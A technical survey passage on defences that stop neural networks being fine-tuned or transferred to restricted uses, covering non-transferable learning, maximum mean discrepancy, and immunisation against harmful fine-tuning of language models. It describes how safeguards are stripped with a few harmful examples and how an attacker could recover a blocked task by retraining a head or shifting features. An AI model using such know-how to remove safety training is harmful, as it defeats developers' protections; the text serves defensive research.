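# Representation-level defences against fine-tuning and domain transfer in neural networks

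## What fine-tuning reuses, and what these defences try to prevent

A neural network trained for one purpose is usually a good starting point for another. Developers rely on this when they continue training a large network on a small set of new examples, which costs far less than building a system from nothing. The same property lets people use a network in ways its developer did not want. A customer can run a licensed image classifier on data outside the licence, and anyone who downloads a language model can train away its refusals. Representation-level defences try to prevent such uses by changing how a network encodes its inputs, so that it keeps working on the data its developer permits, fails on restricted data, and resists being retrained on that restricted data.

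A network computes its output in layers. The vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input, which many papers call "features". Splitting the network at some layer gives two parts. The lower part, the feature extractor $\Phi$, turns an input $x$ into a representation $z = \Phi(x)$. The upper part, the head $\Omega$, turns the representation into an output, so the whole network is $f(x) = \Omega(\Phi(x))$. In an image classifier the head may be a single linear layer.

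A domain is a distribution of inputs together with their correct outputs. For example, product photographs from a shop's website form one domain, and webcam pictures of the same objects form another. The permitted domain (also called source, authorised or harmless) is the data the defender wants the model to work on. The restricted domain (also called target, unauthorised or harmful) is the data the defender wants the model to fail on, and to keep failing on.

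### Why a few examples are enough

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on new data. It can update every weight, or it can freeze the feature extractor and train only a new head. Researchers also train linear classifiers, called linear probes, on frozen representations to test what information is easily available in them. Retraining the head takes little compute, but it can only use what the extractor already encodes. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey and benchmark of defences for image classifiers, reports an attack on one defended classifier using labelled restricted images amounting to a tenth of the training set. Retraining the last layer left accuracy on the restricted domain at 10.0%, about chance, while retraining the whole network raised it to 53.3%.

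The saving in labelled data has a theoretical explanation. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider a learner who has already seen $T$ tasks with $n_1$ examples each and now faces a new task with only $n_2$ examples. Inputs have $d$ dimensions, and a representation with far fewer dimensions, $k$, serves all the tasks. Learning the new task from scratch gives an excess error of order $d/n_2$. Learning the representation first, and then a linear head on top of it, gives

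$$O\!\left(\frac{dk}{n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2}\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the pooled data from earlier training grows. After enough pretraining, only $k/n_2$ matters, so the number of new labels needed depends on the size of the representation, $k$, instead of the size of the input, $d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 50$, this reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 200, ignoring constants.

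The result for linear representations rests on three strong assumptions: one true representation suits both the old and new tasks, the old tasks are varied enough to use all $k$ of its directions, and the old inputs vary in every direction in which the new ones do. Real networks meet these conditions loosely at best, but the conditions suggest that a defence could remove the directions a restricted task needs from the extractor, so that an attacker would lose the advantage of reusing it. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) requires a successful defence to make the harmful task harder with the defended extractor than on the raw inputs, for an attacker who trains only a linear head by gradient descent.

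A pretrained network offers more than reusable features, however. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned them on other photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays. Pretraining helped most on the photographs, but it also helped on the drawings and X-rays. They then cut the new images into blocks and shuffled the blocks, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the network had been reusing visual features. But pretraining kept its advantage in training speed, because pretrained networks still learned shuffled images at a fairly steady pace while randomly initialised ones slowed drastically. A defence that damages features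 may therefore leave an attacker with some of the benefits of pretraining.

Neyshabur and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Two networks fine-tuned separately on clip art from the same pretrained weights ended 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from random weights. There was no performance barrier along the straight line between two fine-tuned networks, so both lie in the same basin of the loss. An attacker therefore usually needs to move the weights only a short distance. General features are mostly in the lower layers, which is a reason to doubt any defence that alters only the top layers.

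### Domain adaptation and its reversal

Sometimes the new domain comes with few labels or none. Domain adaptation is the body of methods for carrying a classifier over in that situation, and the defences described here began by turning it around. An early deep-learning version is that of Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*. They reasoned that if two domains have similar representations, a classifier trained on one will work on the other. They trained a network to minimise

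$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C(X_L, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(X_S, X_T),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classification loss on the labelled images $X_L$ with labels $y$, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between the representations of the original domain $X_S$ and the new domain $X_T$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how hard training pulls the two together.

The test used 31 categories of office objects. Without any webcam labels, the method reached 59.4% accuracy when transferring from shop photographs to webcam pictures, compared with 52.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. With three labelled webcam pictures per category, or 93 in total, it reached 84.1%. Alignment therefore helped, but the labelled pictures helped much more, and an attacker who can label even a little restricted data has a similar advantage.

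Two quantities from information theory make the aims of adaptation and its reversal more precise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log P(x)/Q(x)]$ measures how poorly a distribution $Q$ approximates a distribution $P$, and is zero only when the two are equal. The mutual information $I(Z;X) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z\mid X{=}x)\,\|\,P(Z))]$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$, and is zero when the two are independent. If $Z$ is the representation of an input and $N$ is the domain the input came from, the aim of adaptation is to reduce $I(Z;N)$ towards zero, so that the domain can no longer be inferred from the representation.

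Non-transferable learning (NTL; Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to stay accurate on the permitted domain and become less accurate on the restricted domain. It rewards wrong outputs on restricted data and also pushes the representations of the two domains apart, using the same distance measure that Tzeng and colleagues had minimised. Wang and colleagues added this second term because rewarding wrong outputs alone might only make the head sensitive to the domain and leave the extractor much as it was. The representations of the two domains would then stay similar, and a small number of labelled restricted examples would be enough to repair the head.

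### Commercial protection and harmful fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues designed non-transferable learning (NTL) for commercial use. A good model is expensive to make, and its owner may want to control how it is used after a sale. Earlier schemes encrypted the weights with a secret key, which controls who can run the model but lets every key holder run it on any data. NTL instead restricts the data the model works on, which they call applicability authorisation. In their example, a company trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it to be useless for teenagers. An owner can also use NTL to prove ownership by adding a hidden pattern to some images, treating them as the restricted domain during training, and later showing that a suspect model fails on exactly those images.

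The second purpose is to prevent harmful fine-tuning, which is further training of a released or hosted model so that it performs a task its developer forbade. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) collects early demonstrations that this can take very little data. One group removed the safeguards of eight models with 100 question–answer pairs. Others did it to GPT-4, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with as few as 15 harmful examples. Such models also circulate outside research. A search of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2024 returned 267 results for "uncensored" language models, though many of these serve fiction and role-play. By 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) counted thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. It also reports that altered image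 generators had become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Rosati and colleagues describe their problem as a version of the commercial one, with harmful text as the restricted domain, and Hong and colleagues argue that any existing NTL method could in principle be applied to it. But the two problems differ in two ways. In most NTL experiments the domains share the same labels and differ only in appearance, whereas a harmful answer and a harmless one can draw on much of the same knowledge and command of language. A vendor is also satisfied if the classifier guesses at random on restricted images, but a language model must still understand harmful requests well enough to refuse them.

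### What the attacker holds

The value of a defence depends on how much access the attacker has. An attacker with the least access can only send inputs and read outputs. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) studies this case for image classifiers. Its attackers have a small amount of permitted data and see the model's scores for each class, or perhaps only the predicted label. They may be thieves or paying customers who want to use the model beyond their licence. They cannot retrain the model, so they have to alter the inputs.

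Attackers who hold a model's weights can retrain it, but they differ in what data they have. Some have only permitted data, perhaps the samples that came with a licence. None of it shows the model how to do the restricted task, but the restricted ability may still be recoverable from what the network retains. Others have unlabelled data from the restricted domain. They can use source-free domain adaptation, which adapts a trained model to a new domain using unlabelled data from that domain and none of the original training data. The best equipped have labelled restricted data and can fine-tune on it directly. Hong and colleagues call access to labelled data a strong assumption for image models, where labels may be scarce. For language models such access is normal, because collections of harmful questions with compliant answers are public.

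Fine-tuning services give customers more access than queries alone but less than the weights themselves. The customer supplies the data, and the developer runs the training and can filter the data beforehand or inspect the model afterwards. Language-model researchers often call this "black-box" access, a term that image-classifier researchers reserve for query-only access. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, test hosted fine-tuning and open-weight release separately, using harmful examples mixed into benign data for hosted fine-tuning and only harmful data for open-weight release.

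An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and alter, so its developer cannot undo the release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When testers found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over three million times a month. Users can delete any filter that ships with the weights, and nobody can monitor what they do with their copies. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which proposes turning harmful representations into noise, defines an attack as a path through weight space from the released weights $\theta[0]$ to some harmful $\theta[t^*]$. The attacker chooses the data, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps, while the defender chooses only $\theta[0]$.

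### The four immunisation conditions

Immunisation means changing a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning is slow or fails while harmless fine-tuning still works. Rosati and colleagues split this into four conditions. Write $M_{\theta[t]}$ for the undefended model after $t$ steps of fine-tuning and $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ for the defended one. Let $f$ measure harmfulness, $g$ measure capability, and $\phi$ be the most harmfulness the defender will accept.

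The first condition is resistance. In its strong form, no amount of harmful training takes the model past the threshold:

$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The weak form asks only that crossing the threshold take as many steps as possible, ideally more than the attacker can afford:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min\{\,t : f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) > \phi\,\}.$$

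Rosati and colleagues expect strong resistance to require a theoretical proof, or cryptography that stops anyone from modifying the weights without authorisation. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, which leaves weak resistance as the practical goal. Its value then depends on how much it costs an attacker to overcome, but they estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

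Stability requires the defended model to remain as useful as the original on ordinary tasks before anyone fine-tunes it:

$$g(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}).$$

A defence must keep the model useful, since a developer could otherwise just withhold it. Even wiping the network does not guarantee resistance as researchers measure it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network on 10,000 harmful question–answer pairs, and a classifier scored its answers at 0.82 to 0.86 for harmfulness, above the 0.72 to 0.74 of an undefended chat model after the same attack. They attribute this to the network mimicking text from the dataset. A high harmfulness score $f$ may thus reflect harmful-sounding text with little practical use, so whether a defence counts as resistant depends as much on the choice of measure as on the threshold.

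A defence generalises if it still resists when the attacker trains on a set of harmful examples, $D'_{\text{harm}}$, that has no examples in common with the set used to build the defence, $D_{\text{harm}}$. The two sets may contain the same kind of harm or, in the harder version, different kinds, as when the defender uses toxic text and the attacker uses harmful questions. A defence that fails even the easier version stops only attackers who train on the defender's own examples.

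Trainability requires that harmless fine-tuning work about as well, and about as fast, as before. Let $\ell(t)$ be the lowest loss that the undefended model can reach on a harmless dataset after $t$ steps of training, and let $\ell^*(t)$ be the same for the defended model. The condition is then

$$\ell^*(t_1) \approx \ell(t_2) \quad \text{with } |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number of steps. Rosati and colleagues make this condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. The vendor of a fixed image classifier may not miss it at all. For open language models they expect its absence to backfire: people with harmless projects would want the defence gone and would work on removing it.

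A small demonstration in the same paper tests a defence that meets only some of the conditions. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, to do well on refusals and badly on harmful answers, then attacked it with 300 harmful examples. After 75 steps its answers scored 1.22 on a five-point harmfulness scale, the same as before the attack, and the defence had not degraded its predictions of ordinary web text. But the defended model could no longer learn a harmless task, turning sentences about video games into structured records. It also stopped refusing under attack, and by step 50 it was producing strings of disconnected words. Attacks with higher learning rates than in the main test produced harmful behaviour, and Rosati and colleagues judged the experiment insufficient to establish even weak resistance.

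## Pushing two domains apart with a distance penalty

Non-transferable learning aims to make a model give wrong outputs on restricted data and to widen the gap between the two domains' representations. It combines both aims in a single term, which it subtracts from the training loss of an ordinary image classifier. The version described here needs labelled samples from both domains. Wang and colleagues call it "target-specified" because the owner knows in advance which data to exclude. Another version generates substitutes for that data when the owner does not know.

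### Reversing the goal of invariance

The method begins with the information bottleneck, a theory of what a representation should keep and discard about its input. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ its label, $Z$ its representation, and $N$ a nuisance, meaning a factor other than the label that affects the input. According to the theory, a good representation is sufficient, minimal and invariant. A sufficient representation keeps all the information the input contains about the label, so $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$. A minimal one keeps as little information about the input as possible, and an invariant one contains no information about the nuisance, so $I(Z;N) = 0$.

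Domain adaptation treats the domain as the nuisance $N$ and aims to make the representation $Z$ invariant to it. *Information-theoretic regularization for Multi-source Domain Adaptation* (2021), for example, expresses $I(Z;N)$ through a classifier that predicts the domain from the representation, and trains the network to make $I(Z;N)$ small. Wang and colleagues instead try to make $I(Z;N)$ large, so that the network depends on features peculiar to one domain. They keep sufficiency for the permitted domain but drop minimality. With two equally common domains, $I(Z;N)$ is at most one bit, which it reaches when the domain can always be determined from the representation.

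Their Proposition 1 relates this quantity to two others:

$$I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y\mid N) \;\ge\; I(Z;N).$$

Here $I(Z;Y\mid N)$ is the information that the representation carries about the label once the domain is known. The proof uses the fact that the label and the domain influence the representation only through the input. Processing cannot add information, so $I(Z;X) \ge I(Z;Y,N)$. By the chain rule for mutual information, the right-hand side equals $I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y\mid N)$, and rearranging gives the result.

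Wang and colleagues conclude from the inequality that training should not minimise $I(Z;X)$, and that it should reduce $I(Z;Y\mid N)$ only on restricted data, since the classifier needs label information on permitted data. Both choices raise the left-hand side, but this is only an upper limit on $I(Z;N)$, and raising it does not by itself raise $I(Z;N)$. A representation with thousands of dimensions will typically hold far more than one bit of information about its input beyond the label, in which case the limit was not what kept domain information low. The proposition therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

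### Why rewarding errors may change only the head

The simplest way to act on these lessons is to subtract the restricted-domain error from the usual loss:

$$L^{*} = L_{\mathrm{perm}} - \min(\beta,\ \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{res}}).$$

$L_{\mathrm{perm}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{res}}$ are the average KL divergences between the network's output and the correct label on permitted and restricted data. When the label is a single correct class, standard software computes this divergence as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that class. It is zero for a confident right answer and has no upper limit for a confident wrong one. The factor $\alpha = 0.1$ therefore scales the restricted error down, and the cap $\beta = 1.0$ stops it from dominating. Once $\alpha L_{\mathrm{res}}$ passes the cap, its gradient is zero and only the permitted loss trains the network.

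Wang and colleagues support this loss with their Theorem 1, which states that, for balanced classes, a higher KL loss means lower $I(Z;Y)$. The proof assumes that $I(Z;Y) \le I(\hat Y;Y)$, where $\hat Y$ is the predicted label. But the head computes $\hat Y$ from $Z$, so the inequality that always holds is the reverse, $I(\hat Y;Y) \le I(Z;Y)$. The assumption is true only when the head preserves all the label information in the representation. This excludes the case a defender should worry about, in which the head ignores label information that the representation still contains. Rewarding errors therefore may not be enough to remove label information from the restricted representations.

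Wrong outputs can also be informative. A two-class classifier that always gives the wrong class has an accuracy of zero and a very high loss, but swapping its two outputs makes it a perfect classifier.

The second term of the loss is meant to prevent a practical form of this problem. Suppose ordinary training has produced an extractor that encodes which digit an image shows and, faintly, whether its background is coloured. If the coloured images are the restricted ones, the head can learn to output a wrong digit whenever it detects colour. Accuracy on them then collapses, although the extractor has hardly changed. Preventing this requires a term that the head cannot influence.

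### Maximum mean discrepancy

Optimising $I(Z;N)$ directly is difficult, so Wang and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as a substitute. MMD starts from a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that measures how similar two points are. With the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2}$, identical points have similarity 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the points move apart. If $z$ and $z'$ are representations of permitted inputs and $r$ and $r'$ are representations of restricted ones, then

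$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,r)].$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each domain, and the last is twice the average similarity across domains. The result is large when points resemble others from their own domain but not those from the other. For suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Wang and colleagues call this quantity MMD rather than MMD², and we do the same from here on.

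Their implementation comes from domain adaptation. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) replaced the single kernel with a weighted average of several, using non-negative weights that sum to one. Kernels of different widths emphasise different features of the distributions, so a mixture depends less on choosing one width well.

Long and colleagues penalised the distance between domains in all three fully connected layers at the top of their network, arguing that adapting one layer cannot undo the differences between domains in the others. NTL measures the distance only at the end of the feature extractor. The gradient reaches every layer below that point, but nothing in the loss requires the lower layers to separate the domains. Long and colleagues cite a study by Yosinski and others that found the most general features in those lower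 layers.

### A one-dimensional example

To see how the distance behaves, suppose each representation is a single number and the permitted domain consists of two points, $\{0, 1\}$. With so few points, it matters whether the average similarity within a domain includes each point's similarity to itself. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) explains that including these self-similarities gives a biased estimate of the true distance, while leaving them out gives an unbiased one. The biased estimate is easier to interpret here because it is never negative.

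Each permitted point has similarity 1 to itself and $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ to the other. The average within the permitted domain is therefore $(1 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368)/4 \approx 0.684$, and any restricted pair that is also one unit apart has the same average. Now let the restricted features be $\{0.5, 1.5\}$. Three of the four pairs across the domains are 0.5 apart, with similarity 0.779, and one is 1.5 apart, with similarity 0.105. Their average is 0.610, so

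$$\mathrm{MMD} \approx 0.684 + 0.684 - 2 \times 0.610 \approx 0.15.$$

Moving the restricted pair further to the right gives the following values. The last column is the rate at which MMD would grow if the pair moved further still.

| Restricted features | Average similarity across domains | MMD | Growth per unit of further shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0.5, 1.5} | 0.610 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| {3, 4} | 0.005 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
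| {10, 11} | practically 0 | 1.37 | practically 0 |

Moving the pair from $\{0.5, 1.5\}$ to $\{3, 4\}$ raises the distance about ninefold, but moving it another seven units adds less than 1%. By then the penalty has saturated and its gradient with respect to the shift has vanished, so it no longer pushes the domains apart.

MMD can still rise if points within the same domain move closer together. If the restricted points at 10 and 11 merged into one, their average similarity would go from 0.684 to 1 and MMD from 1.37 to 1.68. If the permitted points merged as well, MMD would reach 2, the highest value possible with a Gaussian kernel. The classification loss limits such merging on permitted data, where the classes must stay distinguishable, but nothing limits it on restricted data.

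In practice Wang and colleagues use five Gaussian kernels, with widths set at a quarter, a half, one, two and four times the average squared distance between points in the batch. Because the widths scale with the data, stretching all the features by the same factor leaves MMD unchanged, so a network cannot raise it just by producing larger numbers. MMD levels off once the gap between the domains is large compared with the spread inside them. Adjusting the widths also weakens the pressure to merge points. For the four points 0, 1, 10 and 11, the average squared distance is about 67. Even with the narrowest of the five kernels, merging the restricted pair would raise MMD by only about 0.03, compared with 0.32 for the fixed kernel.

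### From distance to domain information

Wang and colleagues use their Theorem 2 to justify replacing $I(Z;N)$ with MMD. The theorem assumes that the two domains contribute equally many samples and that each domain's representations lie symmetrically around their centre. Under those assumptions, if the Gaussian-kernel MMD "increases to saturation", $I(Z;N)$ increases too.

It begins by rewriting domain information in terms of the probability densities $p$ and $q$ of the permitted and restricted representations:

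$$I(Z;N) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

$I(Z;N)$ is zero when the densities coincide and one bit when they do not overlap. The proof then uses a known result about support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of points with the widest possible margin. According to this result, the margin between two groups is at most half their (unsquared) MMD. Wang and colleagues conclude that a rising MMD moves the two means apart and shrinks the two variances. They compare the density curves before and after each change and find that both changes raise $I(Z;N)$.

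The middle step is weak because an upper limit on the margin guarantees a small margin when MMD is small, but does not guarantee a large one when MMD is large. The one-dimensional example also shows that distance and information are different. No value occurs in both $\{0, 1\}$ and $\{0.5, 1.5\}$, so a representation already identifies its domain with certainty and carries the full one bit. Moving the second domain to $\{10, 11\}$ raises MMD from 0.15 to 1.37 but adds no domain information. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns smooth densities and not isolated points, but it suggests that MMD measures how easily a simple, smooth function can tell the domains apart more than how much domain information exists.

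Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that domain information rises in practice. At every training round, they trained classifiers to predict the domain from the representation and used them to estimate $I(Z;N)$. In a run on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the estimate increased throughout training.

### The full loss

The complete objective multiplies the restricted error by the distance:

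$$L_{\mathrm{ntl}} = L_{\mathrm{perm}} - \min\!\big(\beta,\ \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{res}}\, L_{\mathrm{dis}}\big),$$

$$L_{\mathrm{dis}} = \min\!\big(\beta',\ \alpha'\,\mathrm{MMD}(\Phi(X_{\mathrm{perm}}), \Phi(X_{\mathrm{res}}))\big).$$

The scaling factors $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are both 0.1, and the caps $\beta$ and $\beta'$ are both 1.0. At each training step, the extractor $\Phi$ turns a batch of permitted images and a batch of restricted images into representations. MMD compares the two sets of representations, the head $\Omega$ makes predictions from them, and one gradient step updates the extractor and the head together.

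Wang and colleagues do not discuss why they multiply the two quantities instead of adding them, but the choice affects how each part of the network learns. As long as neither cap is active, the gradients of the added term are

$$\nabla_{\Omega} = \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{dis}} \nabla_{\Omega} L_{\mathrm{res}}, \qquad \nabla_{\Phi} = \alpha\,\big(L_{\mathrm{dis}} \nabla_{\Phi} L_{\mathrm{res}} + L_{\mathrm{res}} \nabla_{\Phi} L_{\mathrm{dis}}\big).$$

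The head has no influence on $L_{\mathrm{dis}}$, which only scales the gradient that pushes the head towards errors on restricted data. That gradient is weak while the representations overlap. In the one-dimensional example, it becomes about nine times stronger when the restricted pair moves from $\{0.5, 1.5\}$ to $\{3, 4\}$. The extractor's gradient has two parts. One increases the error on restricted data, in proportion to the distance already reached, and the other increases the distance, in proportion to the current error. Adding the error and the distance would allow the network to increase one while leaving the other small, whereas multiplying them means that a small value of either weakens the gradient that increases the other.

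Multiplying the error by the distance discourages the network from changing only its head, but does not prevent it. The distance is bounded above but the error is not, so a network with poorly separated representations can still increase the product by making its wrong predictions more confident. Once the distance has saturated, $\nabla_{\Phi} L_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is close to zero and $L_{\mathrm{dis}}$ acts as a constant, so the loss is effectively $L^{*}$ again with a different scaling factor.

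The cap on the distance has no effect at the published settings. It would take effect only if $\alpha'\,\mathrm{MMD}$ exceeded 1.0, which requires an MMD above 10. The MMD is at most 2 with a single Gaussian kernel or any weighted average of kernels as Long and colleagues define it, so $L_{\mathrm{dis}}$ stays at or below 0.2. If the code instead sums the five kernels, the maximum MMD is 10, and $L_{\mathrm{dis}}$ could reach the cap but not exceed it. Wang and colleagues say they set the caps to keep the added terms from dominating the loss, but the kernel already limits the distance.

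When the inner cap is inactive, the added term is $\min(\beta,\ \alpha\alpha' L_{\mathrm{res}}\,\mathrm{MMD})$, so only the product $\alpha\alpha'$ matters. The appendix varies the two factors separately, so it includes runs that should be equivalent. In one such pair, the permitted domain was STL10 and the restricted domain was CIFAR10, both sets of small photographs of everyday objects. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\alpha' = 0.1$ gave 87.6% accuracy on the permitted domain, while $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha' = 0.05$ gave 82.0%. Restricted accuracy was near chance in both, at 12.2% and 10.3%. Because the two runs have the same objective, the 5.6-point gap in permitted accuracy must come from chance variation or from code that departs from the formula. Small differences in permitted accuracy on these photographs are therefore weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

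### Results on five digit datasets

The main test used five collections of digit images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and USPS contains digits scanned from envelopes by the US Postal Service. SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View. MNIST-M places MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, and SYN-D contains synthetic digits on noisy, complex backgrounds. Each collection served as the permitted domain with each of the other four as the restricted domain, which gives 20 pairs.

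Wang and colleagues used VGG-11, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with a head of three linear layers. They trained on 8,000 images from each domain, tested on 1,000, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Each cell below gives the accuracy (in %) after ordinary training and then after NTL. The permitted domains are on the diagonal, and chance accuracy is 10%.

| Tested on | MNIST permitted | USPS permitted | SVHN permitted | MNIST-M permitted | SYN-D permitted |
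|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 → 97.9 | 84.7 → 8.6 | 52.0 → 9.5 | 97.0 → 11.7 | 60.4 → 10.7 |
| USPS | 86.4 → 14.5 | 99.8 → 98.8 | 69.0 → 14.2 | 80.0 → 13.7 | 74.6 → 6.8 |
| SVHN | 33.3 → 13.1 | 26.8 → 8.6 | 89.5 → 88.4 | 47.8 → 19.1 | 37.8 → 8.3 |
| MNIST-M | 57.4 → 9.8 | 31.5 → 9.8 | 34.7 → 10.2 | 91.3 → 89.2 | 35.0 → 12.5 |
| SYN-D | 35.7 → 8.9 | 37.5 → 8.8 | 55.1 → 11.6 | 45.5 → 10.2 | 97.2 → 96.1 |

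Accuracy on the permitted domain fell by 1.0% to 2.3% of its original value. Accuracy on the restricted domains fell to between 6.8% and 19.1%, and the reported error ranges for NTL are all below two percentage points. For each permitted domain, the relative drop averaged over the four restricted domains was between 78% and 82%. However, in ten of the 20 pairs the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the restricted domain was already below 50%, so some of these barriers had little transfer to block.

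The largest drop in accuracy, from 97.0% to 11.7%, was in transfer from MNIST-M to MNIST. This is a hard case for the defence because both datasets contain the same handwritten digits, and an ordinary classifier trained on MNIST-M's varied backgrounds also works well on MNIST's plain ones. A defended classifier can tell the two domains apart only by the background, so the network must have come to depend on it even though it is irrelevant to which digit an image shows.

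*Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* criticises NTL for this kind of dependence. Methods that only reduce the statistical dependence between domains do not distinguish an image's content from its style, so a network may learn false associations between styles and labels, or treat content as unrelated to the label. The paper expects such methods to do worse when the data shift naturally or when someone alters the images on purpose. With MNIST-M, the barrier might weaken if a user pasted varied backgrounds behind MNIST digits, because the permitted images were made that way.

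Hong and colleagues later reran the method on the digit datasets with a larger network, VGG-13, and fewer domain pairs. Average accuracy on permitted data fell from 97.7% with ordinary training to 95.6% with NTL, while average accuracy on restricted data fell from 56.0% to 12.2%. This confirms the original finding, although the drop on permitted data was slightly larger than in the original experiments.

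The method did much worse in the same benchmark on datasets with more varied images. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, it barely reduced restricted accuracy, from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, which has six domains, it cut restricted accuracy from 9.9% to 1.4% but also cut permitted accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%, making the classifier useless to its owner. The digit datasets are a favourable case because ordinary training already reaches almost 100% accuracy on most of the permitted sets, so the network can lose some accuracy to separation and still be useful.

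### Separated domains can keep their classes

Accuracy near chance shows that the existing head fails on restricted data, but the representations may still contain the information needed to classify the data. The distance term does not guarantee that this information is lost. Wang and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from the formula for MMD, and the one-dimensional example is enough to show why.

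Suppose the left point of the permitted domain $\{0, 1\}$ belongs to class A and the right point to class B. A head that predicts A below 0.5 and B above it classifies both points correctly. Now suppose the restricted domain is $\{10, 11\}$, labelled in the same order. The same head predicts B for both points, so its accuracy is 50%, which is chance for two classes. MMD is 1.37, and no further shift could raise it noticeably, so the defence has succeeded as measured by both accuracy and MMD.

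Yet moving the whole restricted domain preserves the differences between its classes, so the two restricted points are exactly as far apart as they were before the shift. A new head that divides the classes at 10.5 classifies both correctly, and an attacker needs only one labelled example of each class to find it. An attacker who knows the average permitted feature may not even need labels, because they can subtract the difference between the two domain averages, which is 10, from the restricted features and use the old head unchanged.

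In terms of information, if all four points are equally likely, the representation carries one bit about the domain and, within each domain, one bit about the class. Together these are the two bits needed to identify the point, so Proposition 1 holds with equality:

$$\underbrace{2}_{I(Z;X)} - \underbrace{1}_{I(Z;Y\mid N)} = \underbrace{1}_{I(Z;N)}.$$

Domain information and label information are both at their maximum. Theorem 2 concerns only $I(Z;N)$ and cannot limit $I(Z;Y\mid N)$, because the formula for MMD contains no labels. Shuffling the labels of the restricted points would leave the distance unchanged.

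Merging the restricted points also increases the MMD, and merging them completely would destroy the distinction between their classes. But complete merging increases the MMD hardly more than near merging does. With the fixed kernel, restricted features at $\{10, 10.1\}$ give an MMD of about 1.679, compared with 1.684 if both points were at 10. A head with weights ten times larger can still separate the points at 10 and 10.1. Training such a head may take longer, and noise in the features would do more harm, but the class information remains. The adjustable kernels used in practice make the gain from merging even smaller.

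The more serious objection is that the full loss also contains an error term. This term reaches the extractor through $L_{\mathrm{dis}}\nabla_{\Phi}L_{\mathrm{res}}$ and may remove class information that the distance term would leave in place. Because the example shows only what separation allows, an experiment is needed to find out what training produces. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their defended networks only to test whether an attacker could remove an ownership mark, and they used data from the networks' own training set.

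Hong and colleagues come closer to the needed experiment, because they attacked an NTL classifier with labelled restricted images from CIFAR10 and STL10. Training only a new last layer left restricted accuracy at 9.6%, about chance, while adding a new last layer and retraining all the weights raised it to 37.8%. An undefended classifier reaches 65.7% on the restricted domain without this training.

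The first figure suggests that a new linear layer is not enough to recover the task, contrary to a simple reading of the example. But the head in the original NTL design has three layers, and the distance penalty applies below all of them. If Hong and colleagues kept that design, their attack left two layers of the old head in place, and those layers may have discarded the class information before it reached the new one. A more direct test would train an entire new head on the frozen extractor's output and compare its restricted accuracy with that of a head trained the same way on an undefended extractor.

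## Other training objectives that separate or spoil features

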